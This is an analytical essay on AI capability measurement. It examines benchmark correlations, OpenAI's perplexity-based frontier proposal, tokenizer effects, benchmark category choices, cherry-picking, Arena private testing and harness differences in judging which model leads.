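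Zhu also checked whether a single number loses useful information. He hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven, using either their average or three separate factors. For four benchmarks that resemble paid work, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors 81%. The factors also did better on most of the other benchmarks. The average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate. So capabilities do seem to have more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions add little to the prediction.

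*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) found a larger benefit from using several dimensions. It estimated four abilities for each model, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, and this predicted left-out scores much better than a single index. Some of the improvement may come from including groups of humans as extra test-takers, because their strengths are very different from those of AI models. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the four abilities came out differently from run to run until the Policy Lab added assumptions, such as that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones.

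### Why comparing models years apart inflates correlations

A model from 2026 is better than a model from 2020 at nearly everything. Including both in a dataset makes capabilities look closely related, even if they aren't related among models of the same age.

Suppose three generations of models have two members each, with these scores on coding and maths:

- First generation: (20, 30) and (30, 20)
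- Second generation: (50, 60) and (60, 50)
- Third generation: (80, 90) and (90, 80)

Across all six models, the rank correlation between coding and maths is 0.83, but within each generation the model that is better at coding is worse at maths. A high correlation across all the models therefore doesn't imply that the same model leads on both skills in any given generation.

Release dates strongly influence real data. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an estimate of general capability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

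One remedy is to subtract the part of each score that release date predicts and analyse what remains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In Zhu's larger dataset, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. Release date therefore does not fully explain the correlations.

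But removing the time trend doesn't remove differences in model size. A small, cheap model is usually worse at everything than a large one released the same month. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) studied 591 models, and Zhu notes that their general ability correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. If the leading models are all large and expensive, their capabilities may be less closely related than even the adjusted figures suggest.

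Krakauer also used four benchmarks to analyse models from different periods separately. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released later. He connects the last drop to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

Four models are too few to show this, because the first component must then capture at least a third of the variation even if the capabilities are unrelated. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some of the older benchmarks, so the differences between their scores there may have been mostly noise, which lowers correlations.

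Krakauer did find some signs of specialisation. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, competition maths still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, but this largely follows from the method. The first component was close to a plain average of the five scores, and what remains after subtracting an average must add up to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation between five benchmarks about −0.25. The two positive pairs are better evidence that groups of capabilities go together, though they come from only 19 models.

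### Correlations among the leaders

A frontier rule only has to compare a new model with the best existing ones, so the most important question is whether the models that lead in one capability also lead in others. A correlation across hundreds of models mostly reflects how far behind the weaker ones are.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares coding and science scores for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026, which had a correlation of 0.72. But predicting a model's science score from its coding score was typically off by about 8 points, easily enough to change which model leads. Google's models tended to do better at science than their coding scores would suggest, and Anthropic's tended to do worse. The companies reported most of these scores themselves, so differences in how they ran the tests may account for some of the gaps.

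The five models with the highest coding scores in Amin's data were within 1.3 points of one another at coding but spread over 9.1 points at science. The contrast arises partly because he picked the top five at coding, which guarantees that their coding scores are close. Still, it shows that knowing which models are near the top at coding doesn't tell us which one leads at science.

Vision gives a more striking example. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. But on Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, Astra scored 71% and Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Surge AI made the test, but a gap of about 25 points is unlikely to be noise.

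In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had a new leader. But Carbon came first on AutomationBench, and the order of Fable 5.2, Astra and Carbon on that test has a rank correlation of −0.5 with their order on the coding test FrontierSWE. Three models and two tests are too few to show much about capabilities in general, but these models were among those that anyone applying a frontier rule that month would have had to compare.

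Zhu recommends comparing models released around the same time, which would also be the best way to find out how often the rules disagree in practice. But only a handful of leading models exist at any moment, so the correlations among them will always be uncertain. Researchers could instead take each month's leading models over several years and record how often the best model on one dimension was also the best on another.

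### One ability or many

Epoch suggests two explanations for why one component captures so much of the variation. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. The common cause might be how well a model learns to predict text during training.

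In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so companies pay for progress on all of these abilities at once.

Strong correlations between benchmark scores are equally consistent with one capability and with several, as Zhu writes. AI's history doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch points out that AlphaGo was superhuman at go and could do nothing else, while early language models did well on many language tasks without special training for each.

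Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. Amin's data include a similar case, in which DeepSeek's science scores went from 11 points above what its models' coding scores would predict to 5 points below over four releases. Amin attributes this to a change in how the company trained its models. But both figures are within the normal scatter of his data, so the change could also be chance.

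Companies also spend heavily on specialised training data, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. This spending would make little sense if every improvement carried over to everything else. It doesn't rule out the deep world, though, because training on one industry's tasks might also help with others.

Human performance is another reason to doubt that these abilities are inseparable. According to the Policy Lab, most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. Humans can therefore be good at one without being good at the other, though both could still depend on a single ability in models that companies train in similar ways.

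Epoch proposes testing the explanations with a benchmark for an unusual skill that no model has trained on. If the deep explanation is right, scores on it should rise with general capability. If the contingent one is right, they should lag behind, because no developer has worked on that skill. But outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks when the best models do badly on them, which would make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

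A developer could test this more directly by making two copies of the same model, training one further on coding alone, and comparing their scores on maths, vision and hacking. A similar improvement in everything would support the deep explanation, while an improvement only in coding would support the contingent one. The result might be in between, for example if the extra training helped with hacking but not with vision.

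The answer affects how much a frontier rule can miss. In the deep world, a model far ahead at hacking would normally be ahead in general, so an overall index would usually detect it. Small leads on single dimensions would often be noise. In the contingent world, a company could more easily build a model like H, the invented hacking specialist that came only third on the index. It could also avoid working on a capability that would trigger a promise while improving everything else.

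## Replacing many dimensions with one measure of prediction

If one underlying ability explains most of what a model can do, measuring that ability would be simpler than testing coding, maths and vision separately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks developers already have a good way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, he proposes comparing developers by how well their models predict text. He hopes developers will agree on limits that depend partly on this measure, though he doesn't suggest a figure for the first limit.

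### How perplexity works

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the ones before it. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

A base model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To test it, developers take a text that it hasn't trained on and look at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next. If these were *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for a text of *n* tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

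*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)/*n*.

Perplexity is *e*^*L*, so the loss is also the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4:

1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92.
2. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.805.
3. The perplexity is *e*^0.805, or about 2.24.

A model would have a perplexity of 2 if it always narrowed the next token down to two equally likely candidates, one of which was right. The models in OpenAI's figures have perplexities not far from 2. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, as in the formula.

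| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next change | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | major new capabilities, of a kind he can't predict |

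The test text is OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI held out from training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He gives no figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

A simple rule would be that a new base model advances the frontier if its loss on the test text is lower than every rival's. Like an index, this rule can rank any two base models, but it doesn't require testers to choose weights.

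But choosing the test text has a similar effect to choosing weights. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.70 on code and 2.00 on prose, and another has 0.80 and 1.90. If 80% of the test tokens are code, the first model has the lower average loss, 0.96 against 1.02. If only 20% are code, the second model has the lower loss, 1.68 against 1.74.

### Why one number might be enough

Pachocki's argument runs roughly as follows:

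1. New capabilities appear mainly because pretraining makes models better at predicting text.
2. Post-training and prompting mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has.
3. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text.
4. So perplexity tracks the frontier across many kinds of work at once.

The first premise is plausible, since being able to do a proof helps in predicting its last line. Pachocki also points to OpenAI's history, in which new abilities came with better prediction. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. Later models, with losses below 0.8, were far better at cybersecurity and mathematics.

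He adds that benchmarks become outdated. Models had largely mastered the tests of GPT-3's era by the time of GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give GPT-2 most of today's tests. Developers can keep measuring perplexity on the same text for years, so a promise based on perplexity would avoid the problem of an index that changes every few months.

But the history shows only that perplexity and capabilities improved over the same period. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the breakthroughs in mathematics but asks how much of the connection between perplexity and capabilities is there because everything about these models improves over time. The same doubt applies to correlations between benchmarks when the models were released years apart.

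It's also not possible to work out what a model can do from its perplexity alone. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand that these capabilities would appear at these levels. A much older forum comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, suggests why this is hard to predict. Perplexity falls smoothly, while scores on tasks jump. The commenter thinks the smooth curve is an average of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities that each improve suddenly. If so, a small fall in perplexity could include a dangerous jump in hacking ability or no important change.

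### Progress that perplexity misses

Pachocki acknowledges a difficulty with the second premise. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do, but doesn't lower its perplexity.

OpenAI's own plot shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, thezvi points out, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

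Pachocki could reply that GPT-4 already had the ability to reason, and that later training only drew it out. This may be true, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether GPT-5.2 advanced the frontier, because a model can't use an ability that training hasn't yet drawn out.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens without any improvement in perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of the base model behind each. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's general index, the ECI, from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity.

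The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It predicts that if two models have base models with the same perplexity but one came out a year later, the later one will score 6.9 points higher on the ECI. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast as overall progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this holds more widely, a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress.

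This weakens the second premise but gives the first some support, because the rest of the progress came with better prediction. The 52% figure could be too high or too low. Some open-weight developers may have trained their later models for the benchmarks in the index, which would make it too high. But if a limit stopped companies from improving their base models, they would put more effort into post-training and might progress faster there than these 19 models did. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading closed models, especially under a limit.

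### Comparing different laboratories

Perplexity is an average per token, but companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than they were.

The effect can be large. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* counts the tokens in one 2,888-character file. OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces 681, and Anthropic's newest one produces 1,178. Playcode sells coding software, but anyone with the file can repeat the count.

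Suppose an OpenAI model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 on this file. Its total loss is 681 × 0.80, or about 545. If an Anthropic model predicts the file exactly as well, its total loss is also 545, but its log-perplexity is 545/1,178, or about 0.46. The Anthropic model would appear to be far beyond the 0.68 to 0.70 at which Pachocki expects major new capabilities, even though the two models predict the file equally well.

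The remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text itself, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte does this:

bits per byte = total loss/(ln 2 × number of bytes).

If each character takes up one byte, both models get 545/(0.693 × 2,888), or about 0.27. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy and that they weren't yet proposing anything specific. Ivanov also used a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

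The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because the company changed tokenizers with GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the newer tokenizer divides code into fewer tokens, uncorrected figures would understate GPT-5.2's improvement on GPT-4.

Microsoft has already compared its MAI-2 Base directly with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, announced a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and put it in the same range as OpenAI's model. The two figures are on the same scale because the models share a tokenizer and Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested using bits per byte and different test texts to compare other companies' models.

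Even a shared test may favour one company. If the test used code by programmers whose other code was in OpenAI's training data, OpenAI's models would have an advantage over Microsoft's because they would have learned those programmers' habits. A neutral text would avoid this, but the companies would have to keep it out of everyone's training data. Using a neutral text would also let outsiders check the results. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that nobody outside OpenAI can verify its figures, because they come from internal code.

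The choice of code over other text is less of a concern. Critics of OpenAI's plot suggested that recent models look better on it because companies now train them more heavily on code. Ivanov tested this with three collections of text, one of code, one from the web and one of miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The models' perplexities on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed. Correlations between some of the individual datasets were weaker, so testing on a single codebase is riskier than testing on several.

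### What the other companies have said

Anthropic and Google have not matched Microsoft's disclosure. On 30 November, thezvi was still calling on both to publish their figures, even if these could at first be compared only within each company. He writes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named a concrete alternative. He also thinks securities law may be keeping Anthropic from answering, since it had just gone public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

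Anthropic may have given METR similar information for METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that Anthropic didn't let METR publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, strongly suspects that the full report contains perplexity figures, but says he has no inside information.

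According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. This is true, because a model that predicts text well will also predict common mistakes. But this is a point about the metric in general, and we can't infer from it whether Google would accept a shared limit.

### Making a model look worse

Companies that compete for the lowest perplexity have a reason to train on the test text. If a rule limited how low perplexity could go, they would instead have a reason to make a model's perplexity look higher than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects this to be easy, with almost no loss of useful capability.

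Suppose a developer takes a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, multiplies all its probabilities by 0.9, and gives the remaining 10% to a meaningless token that never appears in real text. This raises each term in the log-perplexity average by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so the log-perplexity becomes about 0.865. If the developer then blocks the meaningless token whenever people use the model, the model behaves exactly as before.

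An inspector with full access would notice such a crude trick, but a subtler one might be harder to find. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is still harder to game than most other measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its results on a particular dataset. A company that wanted to avoid a limit might do that, so it matters who runs the test.

### Base models and finished systems

Perplexity can rank base models if testers use the same text, adjust for tokenizers and measure every model at the same stage of training. The last condition is getting harder to meet. Pachocki notes that new methods can blur the line between pretraining and later training, so a rule would have to specify when a base model counts as complete.

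Even then, perplexity ranks base models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller and smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach this minimum. A fixed margin, such as a lead of 0.02, would therefore mean more for later models than for earlier ones.

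A ranking of base models is useful as an early warning, because a developer can measure the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone knows what the model can do. But it doesn't work for comparing finished systems. A company could turn one base model into both an ordinary assistant and H, the invented hacking specialist. Both would get the base model's log-perplexity, even though H scores twice as high on hacking. Measuring the finished systems instead wouldn't solve this, because post-training doesn't aim to make a model better at predicting OpenAI's code.

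Pachocki wants OpenAI's proposed limits to use other measurements as well as perplexity, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, repeated this eight days later. These would presumably include tests of skills such as coding and hacking, so someone would again have to decide how to combine them.

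Microsoft's model shows why they would be needed. MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, ranks ahead of GPT-4, at 0.91, and so presumably ahead of the base model behind GPT-5.2. But Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported in mid-October that the Microsoft model, which it calls MAI-Base-2, was still in post-training. GPT-5.2 had already been post-trained, so a customer who wanted a working assistant that month might well have found it better.

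## How category boundaries create or remove a lead

Before a rule can compare models on coding, hacking and other skills, someone has to decide what counts as a separate skill. The invented models P, Q and N had scores on four capability dimensions, but a tester could just as easily have split coding into writing new programs and repairing old ones, or treated coding and maths as a single skill. Granularity is how finely testers divide capabilities into dimensions, and changing it can change whether N advances the frontier even if every test result stays the same.

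### Splitting, merging, duplicating and dropping

Here are the three models' scores again, with their averages:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Computer use | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Q | 70 | 75 | 45 | 80 | 67.5 |
| N | 82 | 65 | 60 | 68 | 68.75 |

Suppose a tester adds a second maths test on which each model gets the same score as on the first. Maths now counts twice, so Q's average rises to 69, N's falls to 68, and Q takes the lead. If the tester had added a second coding test instead, N would lead Q by 71.4 to 68. The verdicts under the other three rules stay the same, because a duplicate test produces no win or loss that the original didn't.

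Real benchmarks are rarely exact duplicates, but a list with three olympiad-style tests and one vision test still gives maths about three times the weight of vision. An index can prevent this by fixing the weight of each category rather than each test. If maths gets 25% however many maths tests there are, N keeps its average of 68.75. This stops working if someone makes one of the tests its own category.

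Suppose the tester keeps the original tests but averages coding, maths and vision into one category called reasoning. Q scores 75 on it, N 71.7 and P 70, so N's lead at coding disappears. N still leads at computer use. With equal weights for the two categories, N's overall lead over Q grows from 1.25 points to 5.8, because computer use now makes up half the total.

The tester might then drop computer use, arguing that it is a product feature because it depends on software that takes screenshots and clicks the mouse. That leaves one category, in which N scores 71.7 and Q scores 75, so N fails all four rules. Both changes were needed, because N would still have led at coding if the tester had dropped computer use without merging the rest. A tester who favoured N could have dropped maths and vision instead, and N would have dominated both rivals.

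Splitting a category can remove a lead as well as create one. If the two scores are parts of a single category, the earlier model with (70, 70) has a higher average than its rivals with (90, 40) and (40, 90), so it leads the category. After a split, it leads neither part, and each rival leads one. A split can leave a leading model with no lead only if it has at least two rivals, because a model with a higher average than its only rival must beat that rival on at least one part.

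However, splitting a category can never create dominance. If N scores lower than Q in maths, and the maths score is an average of several parts, N must score lower than Q on at least one part, no matter how many there are. Otherwise, N's average would be at least as high as Q's.

The table below shows how each change can affect a model's verdict. "Gain" means a model that failed the rule may now pass it, and "lose" means a model that passed may now fail. The entries apply when there are no ties and a merged category's score is the average of its parts.

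| Change to the list | Any-dimension rule | Dominance rule | Non-dominated rule | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a category | gain or lose | lose only | gain only | gain or lose |
| Merging categories | gain or lose | gain only | lose only | gain or lose |
| Duplicating a category | no change | no change | no change | gain or lose |
| Dropping a category | lose only | gain only | lose only | gain or lose |

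A tester who keeps merging ends up with a single category, and all four rules then give the same verdict.

Whether two benchmarks count as one capability or two can determine which model leads. In a table from autumn 2026, Google DeepMind lists two benchmarks under "agentic coding" for its model Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Hydrogen beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on SWE-sweep, 13.5% to 3.1%, but lost on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 57.0% to 63.9%. Each model has one lead if the benchmarks are separate dimensions, but averaging the scores puts Hydrogen ahead at agentic coding, 35.3% to 33.5%.

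### Launch tables

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, its table had the model state-of-the-art on nineteen diverse benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. It also had a row that Gemini 3 lost. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, copied out the rows, including these three on coding:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition problems, scored by a rating) | 2,439 | 1,418 | 2,243 |
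| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 54.2% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 76.2% | 77.2% | 76.3% |

Whether Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the three at coding depends on what counts as coding. It led in solving competition problems and in working at a command line, but came last in repairing software. That last gap was only one point on a test of 500 tasks, which is well within the noise.

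Google's launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, compares the model with all others for some skills and only with Google's earlier models for others. It calls Gemini 3 the "best model in the world for multimodal understanding", meaning work with images and video as well as text. For coding in general, it calls Gemini 3 Google's best model so far. It claims first place on one coding leaderboard, WebDev Arena, but on SWE-bench Verified, where rivals had higher scores, it compares Gemini 3 only with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

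Six days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) called its new model "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use". It first presented a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test on which Gemini 3 had trailed. Both "best in the world" claims could be true because they covered different categories, and with enough categories, nearly every strong developer can lead in at least one.

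"Agents" is probably the vaguest of Anthropic's three categories. Google's main evidence that Gemini 3 could work for long periods without help was Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to Kellogg's figures, Gemini 3 Pro ended with $5,478, Sonnet 4.5 with $3,839 and GPT-5.1 with $1,473. People who judge agents by how well they run a business may well disagree with people who judge them by how well they program about which company makes the best agent.

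A more recent example is Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model came first on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, with a score of 58.6. But Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better on two coding tests, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, in Google's own comparison. So Neon led at coding on a combined score but trailed on two individual tests, much like the model with (70, 70).

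Companies can make narrower claims that are easier to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) claims the best results on coding and knowledge-work evaluations, names two of them, and says the model is behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. The coding claim is still broader than the evidence, because Opus 5 led on Frontier-Bench but its best score on CursorBench, another coding test, only came within 0.5% of the older Claude Fable 5's.

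### How much a choice of tests can change

The launch tables show that companies emphasise their strengths, but not how far a company could take this if it tried. Finding that out requires every system's result on every test. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) had such results for 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on datasets covering areas such as tourism, retail sales and web traffic.

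Papers that introduce a forecasting method typically test it on three to six datasets. Roque and colleagues therefore looked for the small set of datasets on which each method ranked highest. With four datasets, they could make 6 of the 13 methods (46%) look like the best and 77% look like one of the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three.

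Informer, a deep-learning method, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. It would still have ranked first overall on a suitably chosen set of five datasets. ETS, a classical method, had much steadier rankings, but a paper that reported results on only a few datasets might not have shown this.

The percentages probably don't carry over directly to language models. Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so it should be harder to make a weak model look like the best one. But the leading models are often within a few points of each other, and the choice among those models is what matters for a frontier rule.

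*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes a similar point with a deliberately silly method. The archive is a collection of datasets for testing programs that classify time series. The method discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. It beat the ordinary method on each of 20 hand-picked datasets, but a test on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea.

### Choosing which version to enter

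A company can also choose which version of its model represents it. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site run by LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and beating a strong model raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested several versions privately and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

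Picking the highest-rated of several versions can raise a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters identical copies of one model, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated of 10 copies will score about 15 points too high, and the highest-rated of 27 about 20.

To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

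LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that can discard its lower score benefits from that error. LMArena's better reply is that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so early luck matters less over time. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as more votes come in.

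Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size. Its summary of the findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena correctly objects that the result depends on how much the simulation lets versions differ. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A 50-point gain therefore requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while LMArena's own estimate implies only about 5.

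If the versions really differ in quality, the gain from choosing the best one doesn't shrink with more votes. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. But the model Arena voters prefer may not be better at other things. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would raise a model's rating on the site.

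Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and LMArena is defending its own ranking. But neither side disputes that private testing happens. Singh and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

### The test harness

A model needs a harness to play a game or repair software. The harness is the software that gives the model information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers between steps. Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different harnesses, in which case they are effectively results on two different tests.

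ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's scores depended heavily on which one it used:

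| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum with the Standard harness increased the score by 27.5 points. Changing the harness while leaving reasoning effort at none increased it by 61.5 points.

Astra set a record with both harnesses, but an earlier lead depended on which harness was used. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol with its own settings, which also kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history, and reported 38.3%. That put Sol about 8 points ahead of Opus 5 instead of 22 points behind.

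Neither comparison is clearly fair. The comparison of 38.3% with 30.2% mixes two setups, but The Decoder reports a dispute about whether the official harness used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available to Claude. In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

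People can easily miss such differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the press, including TNW itself, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an enormous improvement, but the other comparison would have led readers to believe it was a jump from near failure to near perfection.

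The same issue affects coding. Google reports that Neon scored 12.8% on SWE-sweep with mini-SWE, a simple harness, and 39.0% with Antigravity, Google's own software for AI agents. It says Neon leads in both cases. A rival's mini-SWE score would be a poor comparison for the 39.0%, because switching from mini-SWE to Antigravity more than tripled Neon's score.

Permission to use tools is another boundary. BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* notes that Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a maths competition, AIME 2025, but only tied with it when the models could run code. Gemini therefore has one lead at maths if the two versions of the test are listed separately, but none if only the version with code is listed.

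### Which rivals count

Leaving out a rival can never hurt a new model under any of the four rules, because each rule requires the model to meet a condition against every rival. Without Q, N would lead at maths as well as at coding and computer use, since it beats P by 65 to 60. It would also need only two more points on vision to dominate the whole comparison set.

Companies often compare a model only with others of similar size or price. Google writes that Neon ranks ahead of "comparable models" on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and third overall. Republic World gives the scores as 61 for Neon, 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. A buyer choosing among mid-priced models may find this comparison the most useful. It doesn't show an advance of the frontier as a whole, and Google acknowledges that two larger models ranked higher.

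A comparison can also be limited to one company's models. The table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) compares the new model with two other Anthropic models. This can help customers decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show a lead over other companies.

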